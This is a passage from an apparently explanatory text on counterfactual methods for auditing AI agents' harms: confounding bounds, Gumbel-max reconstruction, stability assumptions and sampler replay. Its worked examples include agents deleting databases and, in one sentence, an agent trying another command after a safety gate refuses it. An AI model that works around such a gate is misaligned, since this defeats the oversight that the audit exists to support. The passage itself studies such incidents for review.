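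A standard teaching example illustrates the method. It has a hypothetical million HIV patients with two chances to receive treatment. The outcome is the count of CD4 immune cells, where higher is better. The analysis allows for a hidden confounder at the first treatment but not at the second. If doctors treat everyone both times, the average count lies between 140.1 and 156.4. No other fixed plan can average more than 134.9, so treating everyone both times is the best fixed plan regardless of the hidden confounder's effect.

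The range is narrow because the hidden cause could change only a patient's viral load between the treatments, and the average count after a second treatment is fairly high either way. With confounding at every step, the calculation assigns the unseen cases to the worst situation each time, and the range can approach 0 to 100%. The calculation also assumes the logged probabilities are known exactly. For an agent, a brief server outage that made a user step in might count as a one-step cause, but the user's lasting knowledge that a system is fragile would not.

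### Defending a chosen factor

An auditor cannot determine the right factor from any log. Namkoong and colleagues suggest finding the factor at which the audit's conclusion would change. If the company in the database example will accept a harm rate of up to 10%, the conclusion changes at a factor of 4.3, where the upper limit reaches 10%. The auditor then has to argue about whether a hidden cause could be that strong, which is easier than defending an exact value for the factor.

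One way to judge how strong a hidden cause might be is to look at the strength of the causes the log records. Suppose users let the agent apply 75% of changes in small repositories and 60% in large ones. The odds are 3 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, so repository size shifts them by a factor of 2. To overturn the conclusion, a hidden cause would have to shift the odds by a factor of about 4, which is twice the effect of repository size on the logarithmic scale that *Calibrated sensitivity models* (McClean, Branson and Kennedy, 2024) uses for this comparison.

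They warn that an analyst can abuse the comparison by picking weak recorded causes, which makes the required hidden cause look implausibly strong. Leaving out one variable at a time can also mislead when several carry the same information. If the log records both repository size and the number of contributors, removing either one changes little, so the auditor should also remove them together. The measured strength is an estimate, and McClean and colleagues show that accounting for its uncertainty can make a conclusion either more or less secure.

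Even a comparison made in good faith can be wrong, as in the database example, where the hidden cause was much stronger than repository size and the true rate was above 10%. *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) cautions that such benchmarks cannot rule out confounding. They show how strong a hidden cause would have to be, but not whether one exists.

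Namkoong and colleagues recommend asking the people who made the decisions, such as doctors in a hospital. An agent auditor can ask developers why they took over from the agent, and then look for that information outside the log. For example, a company's deployment records may show which tables other programs used. By looking up even 200 randomly chosen changes, the auditor could roughly measure how far this cause shifted the odds. If those changes included enough harmful cases, the auditor could correct the estimate directly.

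## Reconstructing what would have happened in one episode

The estimates so far are harm rates for a population of episodes. Someone reviewing a single incident, such as the deletion of SaaStr's database, wants to know whether another policy would have prevented that harm. One way to answer this is to reconstruct the episode in a structural causal model, keeping its circumstances fixed and changing only the policy.

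### Infer the noise, replace the policy, rerun

Suppose a coding agent starts a database migration, the migration fails halfway, and the company loses data. The log records the failure but not its cause. The auditor knows that the disk is full in 2% of migrations and the connection drops in another 1%, and that either problem makes the migration fail. The target policy would check the free disk space first and stop if there was too little.

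The reconstruction has three steps, which Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction:

1. **Infer the noise from what the log shows.** The migration failed, so either the disk was full or the connection dropped. A full disk is twice as common, so its probability is now two-thirds.
2. **Replace the policy.** In the model, the auditor swaps the logging policy for the target policy and changes nothing else.
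3. **Rerun the model with the inferred noise.** If the disk was full, the target policy stops in time. If the connection dropped, the company loses data as before.

The target policy would therefore have prevented this loss with probability two-thirds. Trying the target policy on a new migration would not reveal this, because 97% of new migrations go well under either policy.

An episode with many steps needs this inference at every step. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*. Each logged step gives evidence about the noise at that step, and the model then predicts what would have happened with the same noise after a different action or in a different state. After the first deviation from the log, the agent may be in a state the logged agent never reached, and the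 prediction relies more and more on the model.

The logged episode rarely determines the noise exactly, so the auditor draws many noise values that fit it, reruns the model with each, and reports the share of reruns that end in harm.

### Why the reconstructions average out

Oberst and Sontag state a lemma that connects these single-episode answers to the averages of the earlier methods. If the auditor reconstructs every logged episode under the target policy, the average harm across the reconstructions equals the target policy's harm rate. Write $u$ for all the noise in an episode and $\tau_T(u)$ for the episode that the target policy produces when the noise is $u$. The lemma is

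$$J(\text{target})=\sum_\tau p_L(\tau)\sum_u p(u\mid\tau)\,h(\tau_T(u)),$$

where $p_L(\tau)$ is the probability of episode $\tau$ under the logging policy. The inner sum is the reconstruction of one logged episode, and the outer sum averages over the log.

The proof takes three steps. In a structural causal model, the policy and the noise together determine the whole episode, so the target policy's harm rate is an average over the noise:

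$$J(\text{target})=\sum_u p(u)\,h(\tau_T(u)).$$

The noise has the same distribution whichever policy is running, so the auditor can sort its values by the episode that the logging policy would have produced from them:

$$p(u)=\sum_\tau p_L(\tau)\,p(u\mid\tau).$$

Putting this expression for $p(u)$ into the line above it and summing over $u$ first gives the lemma.

In the migration example, 30 of 1,000 migrations fail. Each of those 30 has a one-third chance of failing under the target policy too, so we expect 10 of them to fail. The other 970 had enough disk space and a working connection, so they would still succeed. The average probability of failure across all 1,000 migrations is therefore 1%, which is the rate of dropped connections and so the target policy's true harm rate.

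The lemma also breaks down the difference between two policies into contributions from individual episodes. An auditor who has estimated that a new policy would lower the harm rate by 2 percentage points can look up which logged episodes account for the reduction.

All of this assumes that the model is right. If it isn't, reconstruction can still be more accurate than simulating new episodes from the model. Buesing and colleagues expect this when the model is right about how events follow from the noise but wrong about the noise's distribution. Suppose the auditor believes that connections drop in 2% of migrations, when the true rate is 1%. Simulating new migrations under the target policy would give a harm rate of 2%. Reconstruction starts from the 3% of migrations that failed in the log and attributes half of them to the connection, which gives a harm rate of 1.5% and so removes half of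 the error.

The lemma doesn't establish that any single reconstruction is correct. It holds for every noise model that reproduces the right probabilities, even if two such models disagree about every episode. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) train agents by comparing what happened with what other actions would have led to under the same luck. They point out that any causal model consistent with the environment's probabilities works for this, because the training signal only has to be right on average. An incident reviewer can't use just any such model, because the review depends on what would have happened in one particular episode.

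### One observation, two answers

The migration example had a clear answer because the auditor knew the two causes and how each would play out under the target policy. Often the auditor knows only the probability of each outcome after each action. Oberst and Sontag show with a four-outcome example that these probabilities are not enough:

| Outcome | Probability under the action taken | Probability under the other action | Ratio |
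|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 2.5 |

The ratio is an outcome's probability under the other action divided by its probability under the action taken. Outcome 4 is the harm, and the log records outcome 2. The auditor wants to know whether the other action would have caused harm.

One way to build a noise model is to draw a random number between 0 and 1 and divide that interval into one segment per outcome, each as long as the outcome's probability. The outcome is the one whose segment contains the number. If the segments are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the observed outcome, 2, runs from 0.25 to 0.50 under the action taken, so the number must lie in that range. Under the other action, outcome 1 has no length, outcome 2 runs from 0 to 0.25, and outcome 3 runs from 0.25 to 0.50. The other action would therefore have led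 to outcome 3, and the probability of harm is 0.

If outcome 4 comes before outcome 3 instead, nothing changes under the action taken, and the number still lies between 0.25 and 0.50. But under the other action, outcome 4 now covers the range from 0.25 to 0.75, so the probability of harm is 1.

Both orders give every outcome the right probability under both actions, so the auditor could not tell them apart using any log or experiment, however large. The same was true of the 1,000 look-alike runs earlier. Monotonicity was enough to resolve that case, but with four outcomes the auditor needs a different assumption.

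### Counterfactual stability

Oberst and Sontag noticed something odd about the order 1, 2, 3, 4. The other action makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves the probability of outcome 2 alone, but the model claims that it would have turned outcome 2 into outcome 3. They propose to exclude such changes with an assumption called *counterfactual stability*: an outcome changes only if some other outcome became relatively more likely than the observed one. In symbols, let $p$ be the probabilities under the action taken and $p'$ those under the other action. After observing outcome $i$, the other action can lead to a different outcome $j$ only if

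$$\frac{p'_j}{p_j}>\frac{p'_i}{p_i}.$$

In the example, outcome 2 has a ratio of 1. Stability excludes outcome 3 because its ratio is lower, and outcome 1 can't occur under the other action. The counterfactual outcome must therefore be either 2 or 4.

Stability doesn't determine which episodes the additional harm comes from. The order 1, 2, 4, 3 satisfies stability and always turns outcome 2 into harm. Another model that satisfies it always leaves outcome 2 unchanged, and the additional harm comes from episodes that had ended in outcomes 1 and 3. The probability that an episode with outcome 2 would have ended in harm can therefore still be anything from 0 to 1.

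Oberst and Sontag prove that stability implies monotonicity when there are only two outcomes. If an auditor records each episode only as harmful or harmless, treats it as a single draw and uses a stable noise model, they have assumed that the policy with the lower harm rate causes no harm in episodes that would have been harmless under the other policy.

### The Gumbel-max model

To get a single number, Oberst and Sontag chose one particular model that satisfies stability. The *Gumbel-max model* gives each outcome a random bonus $g_j$, adds it to the logarithm of the outcome's probability, and picks the outcome with the largest total:

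$$Y=\arg\max_j\,\{\log p_j+g_j\}.$$

The bonuses are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, which a computer produces as $-\log(-\log v)$ from a random number $v$ between 0 and 1. This distribution makes each outcome $j$ win with probability exactly $p_j$. Statisticians have long used the formula to draw random outcomes. Oberst and Sontag proposed treating the bonuses as the fixed circumstances of an episode, so they stay the same when the action changes.

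The model satisfies stability because changing the action changes each outcome's total only by the change in the logarithm of that outcome's probability. A different outcome can have the highest total under the new action only if its probability changes by a larger factor than that of the original outcome.

To reconstruct one step, the auditor draws bonuses that fit the observed outcome $i$ and reuses them:

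1. Draw the winning total $M$ from the standard Gumbel distribution. The bonus of the observed outcome is $g_i=M-\log p_i$.
2. For every other outcome $j$, draw a total below $M$. With a new random number $v_j$ between 0 and 1, this total is $-\log\!\big(e^{-M}-\tfrac{\log v_j}{p_j}\big)$. Subtract $\log p_j$ to get the bonus $g_j$.
3. Add the same bonuses to the logarithms of the new probabilities $p'$ and see which outcome has the largest total.
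4. Repeat many times and count how often each outcome wins.

If an outcome was impossible under the action taken, the log contains no information about its bonus, so the auditor draws that bonus afresh in step 2. A simpler but slower method is to draw all the bonuses at random and discard every set that doesn't produce the observed outcome.

In the four-outcome example, outcome 2 keeps its total because its probability is the same under both actions. Outcome 3's total falls, and outcome 4's rises by $\log 2.5$, or about 0.92. The other action would therefore have caused harm if outcome 4's original total was less than 0.92 below outcome 2's. Otherwise, the result would still have been outcome 2.

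The auditor can calculate how often that happens without simulation. Outcome $i$ wins under both actions if its bonus exceeds every other bonus $g_j$ by at least the logarithm of $r_j$, where $r_j$ is the larger of $p_j/p_i$ and $p'_j/p'_i$. This is the same contest as a single draw in which outcome $i$ has weight 1 and each other outcome has weight $r_j$. Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, use this to prove that outcome $i$ wins both times with probability $1/(1+\sum_{j\ne i} r_j)$. Dividing by $p_i$, the probability of what the log already shows, gives

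$$P(i\text{ stays}\mid i\text{ observed})=\frac{1/p_i}{1+\sum_{j\neq i}\max\left(\dfrac{p_j}{p_i},\dfrac{p'_j}{p'_i}\right)}.$$

For outcome 2, the three maxima are 1 for outcome 1, 1.2 for outcome 3 and 2 for outcome 4. The result is 4/5.2, or 0.77, so the probability of harm is the remaining 0.23.

The same calculation for every possible observation shows how the lemma works out in this example:

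| Observed outcome | Share of episodes | Harm, order 1, 2, 3, 4 | Harm, order 1, 2, 4, 3 | Harm, Gumbel-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0% | 0% | 63% |
| 2 | 25% | 0% | 100% | 23% |
| 3 | 30% | 100% | 17% | 28% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | | 50% | 50% | 50% |

On average, all three models give the true probability of harm under the other action, but their results differ for almost every episode that did not end in harm.

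The Gumbel-max model works for any number of outcomes, is easy to compute, and can be added to any model that gives probabilities, but none of this is evidence that the world works this way. The intuition behind it, that outcomes should not change without a reason, doesn't single it out either. Outcome 2 is equally likely under both actions, so a noise model could keep it every time, but Gumbel-max changes it in 23% of cases. Lorberbom and colleagues prove that no single noise model can keep the observed outcome as often as possible for every pair of distributions. They suggest choosing the noise model that suits the task, for example the one that gives the least variable estimate of an average effect. That makes sense for averages, but a court or an incident reviewer could hardly accept it as a reason to believe a model's result for one case. Lally and colleagues report that analyses of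 this kind still typically assume Gumbel-max. They instead compute bounds over a wider set of noise models.

### Reconstructing an agent's episode

For a language-model agent, an auditor does not have to infer all of the noise. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, and a sampler picks one using random numbers. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) builds the sampler from the Gumbel-max formula. If the sampler picked token A when A had probability 0.6 and B had 0.4, it will pick A again with the same random numbers after a change to the prompt raises A's probability to 0.7. Because the Gumbel-max model here describes a known program rather than an assumed natural process, an auditor who has the random numbers can check the result by running the program.

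Reusing the noise in this way may still not give the auditor the comparison they want. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that it always raises the probability of the logged token. The reconstruction therefore favors the logged wording, but the auditor cares about the decision that the wording expressed. Once two versions of a message differ in length, the random numbers for the fortieth token may also apply to unrelated words. For much the same reason, *Causal Agent Replay* draws new random numbers after each change and leaves sharing them between diverging runs to future work.

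The environment's noise is harder to recover than the agent's. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) studies an agent that configures a mobile-phone base station from an operator's written request. The goal is to predict what the network would have done if the operator had asked for something else. The method reuses the agent's sampling noise and trains a neural network to infer the environment's noise from the logged network measurements. It then runs a simulator of the network with the inferred noise and the new request.

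This reconstruction, which used a simulator but kept the circumstances of the episode, was more accurate than a new run on the "real" network. Over 100 test cases, its average error for the time series of data speeds was 0.15, compared with 0.28 for running the new request afresh on the "real" network and 0.33 for running it afresh in the simulator. Its error in predicting the share of time above 5 megabits per second was 3 percentage points, compared with 14 and 18.

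However, the "real" network was also a simulation, so Farzaneh and colleagues could find the right answer by rerunning it with the same random seed. Their simulator of that network used the same software with simpler radio and traffic models. The test shows that one can infer hidden circumstances when the simulator is built much like the system. It doesn't address the problem of two noise models that fit equally well, because the seed defined "the same circumstances".

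Many tools for diagnosing agents skip the inference and rerun the agent from a saved state with new random numbers. The rerun may then turn out differently by chance alone. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measured this in a simulated back office where an agent handled refunds and stock and the environment had no randomness. They took 78 failed runs of tasks that the agent had failed at least twice in three attempts. They restored each run to an early step and had the agent repeat its original action and continue, five times. In 16 of the 78, the agent succeeded at least twice without any correction. Of 65 runs that had originally succeeded, 24 failed at least twice when replayed.

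A single successful rerun with a new safeguard is weak evidence that the safeguard would have prevented the original failure, because a rerun without it might also have succeeded. Canale and Soulis subtract the success rate of unchanged reruns, which they call a placebo, from the success rate after a correction. The difference is a sound estimate of how much the correction helps from the point where it is made. But it averages over the randomness after that point, so it doesn't show what would have happened under the same randomness as the original run.

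### The sepsis experiment

Oberst and Sontag tested their method on simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The simulator tracked four vital signs (heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose) and included three treatments (antibiotics, drugs that raise blood pressure, and mechanical ventilation). Patients died if three or more vital signs were abnormal at once, and went home when all four were normal and all treatment had stopped. One in five patients had diabetes, which made their glucose fluctuate more often.

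The log contained 1,000 patients treated by a nearly ideal doctor. This doctor was a policy computed with full knowledge of the simulator, except that it took a random alternative action 5% of the time. Oberst and Sontag then removed glucose and diabetes from the log, estimated from the remaining data how patients' conditions changed after each treatment, and computed the policy that looked best under those estimates to use as the target policy. They expected the target policy to perform worse than the doctor because it came from limited data with two important variables missing, and it did.

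None of the estimates showed this. The table gives results averaged over 100 repetitions of the experiment. A discharge scores 1, a death −1 and anything else 0, so a score of 0.31 means discharges outnumbered deaths by roughly 31 per 100 patients.

| | Glucose and diabetes hidden | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor, observed | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Target policy, importance weights on the original log | 0.61 | 0.58 |
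| Target policy, importance weights on a second log | 0.32 | −0.04 |
| Target policy, simulated in the learned model | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Target policy, actual | −0.27 | −0.19 |

Every estimate was too high. With glucose and diabetes hidden, the target policy appeared as good as the doctor or far better, although more of its patients died than went home. The estimates were still too high when Oberst and Sontag put both variables back into the log, perhaps because 1,000 patients are few for a model that now had 1,440 possible states instead of 144. Importance weighting also gave estimates that varied too much to be of much use. On the second log, with the variables hidden, 95% of them fell between −0.92 and 0.99.

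Averaging the Gumbel-max reconstructions gave about the same optimistic result as simulating from the learned model, as expected from the lemma. Both calculations use the same model of how patients respond, so reconstruction did not make the average any more trustworthy.

The individual reconstructions were more useful because a doctor can check each prediction against the patient's chart. Oberst and Sontag reconstructed each patient's episode five times under the target policy, then sorted the patients by their actual outcome and their most common reconstructed outcome. In 10% of cases, the patient had died and the model predicted that the target policy would have saved them.

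One of these patients had dangerously low glucose at several points. The target policy would have stopped all treatment anyway, and in all five reconstructions the patient promptly went home. Anyone reading the chart could see that this was wrong and where the model's error came from. The model had learned that patients with three normal vital signs usually go home once treatment stops. That is true of most patients because glucose problems are rare, but the model had no way to recognize the exceptions.

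### Choosing which episodes to read

In this experiment, the method was useful for choosing which charts to read. The 10% was a list of the model's boldest predictions, not an estimate of how many lives the target policy would save. A reviewer could refute those predictions using glucose measurements, which the model lacked. If the hospital had never measured glucose, the review would have found nothing.

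Oberst and Sontag themselves hid the variables, so they knew what to look for, and they did not compare their selection with a random sample of deaths. Their demonstration does not show whether busy doctors would find an unknown flaw in real clinical data this way.

An agent auditor can use the same approach. In the coding case, a reconstruction might show a gate preventing a deletion because the agent gives up after the refusal. An engineer who has watched this agent work may know that it usually tries another command. The reviewer should see the log and the reconstruction side by side from the point where they first differ, along with records the model did not use, such as deployment histories or messages from the user.

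The auditor should also have someone read a random sample of the episodes for which the model predicts no change in outcome. In the sepsis case, those episodes probably included some patients whom the target policy would have killed. A model without glucose data would classify a diabetic patient who went home under the doctor's care as safe. If the review turns up a flaw like this, the auditor has to correct the model and estimate the average harm rate again, because the flaw has distorted that figure too.

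## How much the answer depends on the noise model

An auditor can use Gumbel-max reconstructions to choose which episodes to read, but another noise model may select different ones. In the four-outcome example, suppose the auditor reads every harmless episode in which the other action would more likely than not have caused harm. If the segments are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, these are the episodes that ended in outcome 3. They are the episodes that ended in outcome 2 if the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, and those that ended in outcome 1 under Gumbel-max. The three lists don't overlap, although all three noise models fit any log equally well.

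The share of episodes newly harmed varies less in this example. Harm occurs in 20% of episodes under the action taken and in 50% under the other, so the share must lie between 30% and 50%. All three noise models give 30%, because every episode that ended in harm would also have ended in harm under the other action. Stability guarantees this because the probability of harm grows by the largest factor, so no other outcome could replace it. An auditor who accepts stability therefore knows what share of episodes would be newly harmed, but not which episodes.

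The average harm rate under the other action is 50% with any noise model, as long as the transition probabilities (the chances of each next state after each action) are right. An auditor who needs only an average therefore doesn't have to choose a noise model. If those probabilities are wrong, as in the sepsis experiment, a better noise model won't correct the average.

### Noise models chosen for a purpose

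Lorberbom and colleagues look for the noise model that makes the average difference between two actions' scores easiest to estimate. They draw an outcome for each action from the same noise, score both outcomes, and average the differences over many such pairs. A reliable estimate takes fewer samples when the paired scores tend to be close. Their generalized Gumbel-max mechanism first assigns the episode at random to a hidden group, then makes an ordinary Gumbel-max draw with that group's probabilities. The groups' probabilities average to the true ones, so forecasts stay the same. A neural network learns the grouping that brings the paired scores closest together.

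In a test where the outcomes' scores followed no simple order, the variance of the difference was 0.21 with the learned mechanism, 0.50 with Gumbel-max and 0.91 with segments in a fixed order. When the scores rose steadily from the first outcome to the last, the variance was 8.14 with the fixed segments, 8.76 with the learned mechanism and 14.02 with Gumbel-max. The noise model that gives the lowest variance therefore depends on how the auditor scores the outcomes, which is unrelated to how the world produces them.

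Lorberbom and colleagues also checked how well Gumbel-max avoids changing outcomes without a reason. They prove that it keeps the observed outcome at least half as often as the best possible pairing of the two actions does. In the four-outcome example, it keeps the outcome in 60% of episodes, and the maximum for any noise model is 70%.

*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) mentions one-to-one models as another alternative. They suit measurements such as response times. Each noise value leads to a different outcome, so the logged outcome reveals the noise exactly. Suppose a command took 40 seconds, longer than 90% of such commands. If a run that is slow with one command would also be slow with the other, the alternative command would have taken longer than 90% of its kind, which might be 25 seconds. The auditor gets a single number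 without any Gumbel noise. But a one-to-one model that pairs the slow runs of one command with the fast runs of the other fits the same data and gives a different number. The approach also fails for yes-or-no harm, because many noise values must then lead to the same outcome.

### Bounds in a legal case

An auditor can avoid choosing a noise model by calculating the lowest and highest answers that any noise model would give. *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models* (Haugh and Singal, 2022) does this for a hypothetical lawsuit. An insurer wrongly stops covering a woman's mammograms, and she later dies of breast cancer. The court wants to know the probability that she would have lived if the scans had continued.

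Nobody knows how the cancer developed between scans, so Haugh and Singal drew 100 possible histories that fit the patient's record. They treated the links between outcomes under different circumstances as unknown and searched for the values that gave her the lowest and highest chances of survival.

In one version of the case, the woman has a clear scan, is not scanned again, and dies without a diagnosis. The chance that she would have survived with continued scans was above 85% under every noise model, and it varied by about 10 percentage points across them. The stability assumption narrowed this range to about 5 points, and the assumption that better care never leads to a worse outcome narrowed it to about 1.

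In another version, a scan finds the cancer and she is treated, but she dies shortly afterward. In the model, undiagnosed invasive cancer has about a 15% chance of killing the patient within six months, and treated cancer about 1%. Her death despite treatment therefore suggests an aggressive tumor that earlier detection might not have stopped. The lower end of the range was close to zero.

A civil court requires a probability above one half, so the first claim succeeds without assuming a particular noise model. The second claimant can't meet that standard from these bounds. A simulation that ignored each woman's record gave a chance of survival close to 100% in both cases, because few women die of breast cancer in any five-year period.

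Haugh and Singal showed that Gumbel-max is not the only noise model that satisfies stability, because the range under stability still had some width. Oberst and Sontag had left this question open.

### Bounds from a formula

Haugh and Singal's search had 16,124 unknowns even after they removed impossible combinations, and the longest cases took about two hours. Lally and colleagues replace the search with formulas. Their method applies when the log records the full state at each step and there are no hidden confounders.

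We can treat the noise at a single step as a table that lists the next state for every state and action. With three states and two actions, a table has six entries, so there are $3^6=729$ possible tables. A noise model gives each table a probability. It fits the data if, for every state and action, the total probability of the tables that lead to a given next state matches the probability of that transition in the data.

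A logged step reveals one entry of the table that applied at that step. The auditor wants to know what share of the tables with that entry also lead to harm after the other action. An optimizer could search for the noise models that make this share smallest and largest, but ten states and three actions already give $10^{30}$ tables. Lally and colleagues prove that these two extremes depend only on the outcome probabilities for the logged step and for the alternative.

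Let $p_i$ be the probability of the observed outcome $i$ under the action taken, and $p'_j$ the probability of outcome $j$ under the other action. With no assumption about the noise, the chance that the other action would have led to $j$ satisfies

$$\max\Big\{0,\;\frac{p'_j-(1-p_i)}{p_i}\Big\}\;\le\;P(j\mid i\text{ observed})\;\le\;\min\Big\{1,\;\frac{p'_j}{p_i}\Big\}.$$

This extends the earlier range for the probability of necessity to any number of outcomes. If the observed outcome was nearly certain, both ends are close to $p'_j$, because an expected outcome reveals almost nothing about the noise. If the observed outcome was rare, the range is usually wide, which is a problem for incident reviewers. Suppose a command causes harm in 2% of runs and the logged run is one of them. If an alternative causes harm in 1% of runs, its chance of causing harm in this episode is between 0 and 50%.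 If the alternative causes harm in only 0.1% of runs, the chance is at most 5%, and the reviewer can blame the original command with some confidence.

#### A second assumption

Lally and colleagues add two assumptions to narrow the range. One is stability. The other, *counterfactual monotonicity*, differs from the monotonicity discussed earlier and has two parts:

- The observed outcome is at least as likely in the reconstruction as it would be in a new episode under the other action.
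- An outcome that could have occurred but didn't is at most as likely in the reconstruction as in a new episode under the other action.

Gumbel-max always satisfies the first part, as *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* notes for tokens, but it can violate the second. Lally and colleagues describe a step with three possible outcomes. The middle one occurred, and the other two had been equally likely. In a different state, only those other two are possible, with probabilities of 40% and 60%. Gumbel-max changes these to 35% and 65%, although the observation gives no reason to favor either. Counterfactual monotonicity keeps them at 40% and 60%.

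With both assumptions, the counterfactual probability of an outcome that was possible but didn't occur is at most $\min\{p'_j,\,1-p'_i\}$, unless stability excludes that outcome. Its lower limit is the probability that remains when every other outcome is at its own upper limit. In the four-outcome example, after outcome 2, the upper limit for harm is $\min\{0.50,\,0.75\} = 0.50$. The probability of outcome 2 occurring again could be 1, so the lower limit for harm is 0.

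| Four-outcome example | No assumption | Stability | Both assumptions | Gumbel-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average harm rate, other action | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Share newly harmed | 30 to 50% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Chance of harm after outcome 1 | 0 to 100% | 0 to 100% | 50% | 63% |
| Chance of harm after outcome 2 | 0 to 100% | 0 to 100% | 0 to 50% | 23% |
| Chance of harm after outcome 3 | 0 to 100% | 0 to 100% | 0 to 50% | 28% |
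| Chance of harm after outcome 4 | 0 to 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last two columns give different chances of harm after outcome 1, so an auditor who accepts both assumptions has to reject Gumbel-max.

The formulas apply counterfactual monotonicity only to the logged outcome. If monotonicity holds after every outcome, the range for outcome 2 shrinks to between 25% and 50%. Episodes with outcome 1 would then take up a quarter of outcome 2's probability under the other action, so at most three-quarters of the episodes that ended in outcome 2 could keep that outcome, and the rest would have to end in harm. Gumbel-max's 23% is just below this range.

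#### How wide the ranges are

Lally and colleagues calculated the ranges for several simulated environments. In the two grid worlds, an agent crosses a grid toward a goal, and its moves are more predictable in one than in the other. The table shows the average gap between the lowest and highest probability of an outcome at a single step.

| Environment | No assumption | Stability | Both assumptions |
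|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable grid world | 0.100 | 0.098 | 0.082 |
| Noisy grid world | 0.646 | 0.638 | 0.552 |
| Frozen lake | 0.359 | 0.353 | 0.307 |
| Aircraft control | 0.190 | 0.190 | 0.180 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.138 |

The randomness of the environment matters far more than the assumptions. Lally and colleagues interpret the small differences between columns as a sign that their assumptions don't exclude too many noise models. An auditor could equally conclude that the assumptions, which can't be confirmed from any log, bring little benefit. But the averages leave out any outcome with an upper limit of zero, so they don't show how many outcomes stability rules out completely. The gaps also cover only single steps, and the uncertainty grows over an episode.

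The next experiment used 100 logged episodes from each environment. For each episode, Lally and colleagues chose the policy with the best guaranteed result under their bounds and the policy with the best predicted result under Gumbel-max alone. They then scored each policy under the compatible model that was worst for it. In the sepsis environment, the policies chosen with the bounds averaged 1660, compared with −85 for those chosen with Gumbel-max. In the noisy grid world, the averages were −81 and −230.

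The policy based on the bounds was certain to do better in this comparison, because the method picks the policy with the best worst case. The size of the gap is more informative, since it shows how much worse a recommendation based on Gumbel-max could do if the true noise works differently. Choosing for the worst case can also lower average performance. For one sepsis episode that had ended in catastrophe, the Gumbel-max policy did better on average over 200 compatible models, although neither policy reliably improved on what had happened.

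### When the probabilities are also uncertain

All these ranges assume that the auditor knows the transition probabilities exactly. In a later extension of the method, Lally and colleagues allow for errors in estimating these probabilities. They count how often each next state followed each action, and calculate confidence intervals that, with 90% confidence, all contain the true probabilities. They then find bounds that cover every set of probabilities within those intervals and every noise model that satisfies their two assumptions. If the assumptions are right, the final range contains the true value with at least 90% confidence.

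They tested the extension in the predictable grid world by reconstructing 100 logged episodes under a policy with a true average score of 333.

| Source of the transition probabilities | Average lower bound | Average upper bound | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known exactly | 249 | 387 | 138 |
| Estimated from 1,000,000 paths | 241 | 389 | 148 |
| Estimated from 100,000 paths | 228 | 392 | 164 |
| Estimated from 10,000 paths | 183 | 398 | 215 |

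More data removes most of the estimation error but can't narrow the range below 138, because the noise model is unknown. Every noise model gives the same average, but the range is wide because the method finds the worst noise model separately for each episode, and no single noise model is the worst for all of them. An auditor who wants an average should therefore estimate it directly instead of averaging these bounds.

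The extension also finds the smallest number of logged actions that would have to change to guarantee a given expected score under any noise model. In one grid-world episode, the agent ended up in a fire. With one changed action, most reconstructions avoided the fire, but none reached the goal. With two, more than 60% reached the goal. Gumbel-max often underestimated how many changes were needed, so a reviewer who relied on it might recommend a fix that isn't enough.

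For a language-model agent, the method has the same difficulty as the estimators that weight situations. The auditor has to reduce a long transcript to a short list of states, and the method assumes that the possible next states are known. Lally and colleagues leave hidden confounders to future work.

### Noise that an auditor can replay

A language model's own noise comes from the sampler that picks each token. The sampler is a known program, so the auditor can replay it instead of assuming a noise model.

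*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* describes how to replay a sampler by saving the state of the random number generator at every token. In a common software library, this means storing 16 numbers per token, instead of one for every token in the vocabulary. To find out what the model would have written if its fifth token had been different, the auditor changes that token, restores the generator's state for the sixth, and lets the model continue. Starting again from the original seed would not work, because the sixth token would get the random numbers originally used for the first.

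The researchers tested this on replies to 2,000 questions from two 8-billion-parameter models. They changed one token in a reply and regenerated the rest. The new text stayed closer to the original when they reused the random numbers than when they drew new ones, but it could still diverge. When they changed a captain's name from Lyra to Maeve in a short story, the text followed the original for a few sentences and then reached a different ending. Because the random numbers were the same, the new name must have caused the difference.

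Replay can also reveal harm to individuals that doesn't show up in group statistics. One of the models generated 114 fictional people, with the same median income for men and women. The researchers then changed each person's sex and regenerated the rest of the description with the same random numbers. Income stayed the same or fell for most of the men, and stayed the same or rose for most of the women.

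The auditor has to replay the sampler that the company used. Many systems discard unlikely tokens before sampling, and stability is then not guaranteed even with Gumbel noise. This doesn't matter for an audit, because a replay shows what the software would have done whether or not its behavior is stable. But if the company's sampler divides the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, a Gumbel-max replay simulates a different program. Both programs produce any given text with the same probability, but they can give different results for what would have happened in a particular episode.

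If nobody saved the random number generator's states, the auditor can infer the noise from the text, as *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) does. Many noise values fit the same text, so the result is a spread of possible continuations. This result is valid only if the sampler used Gumbel noise.

The auditor can fix the sampler's random numbers but can't replay users or outside services. A user has no random seed, and a payment service won't return to its earlier state. After the agent first deviates from the logged run, the auditor has to consider a range of possible replies each time it contacts a user or service. Each reply changes what the agent reads next, and therefore what it writes, even with the same random numbers.

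### Do the assumptions suit agents?

Stability compares the probabilities of the same outcome under two actions, so it can rule out counterfactuals only when the actions have some possible outcome in common. Lally and colleagues note that when they have none, stability and counterfactual monotonicity hold automatically and rule nothing out. This is a practical problem for agents, because a tool's output often depends on the exact command.

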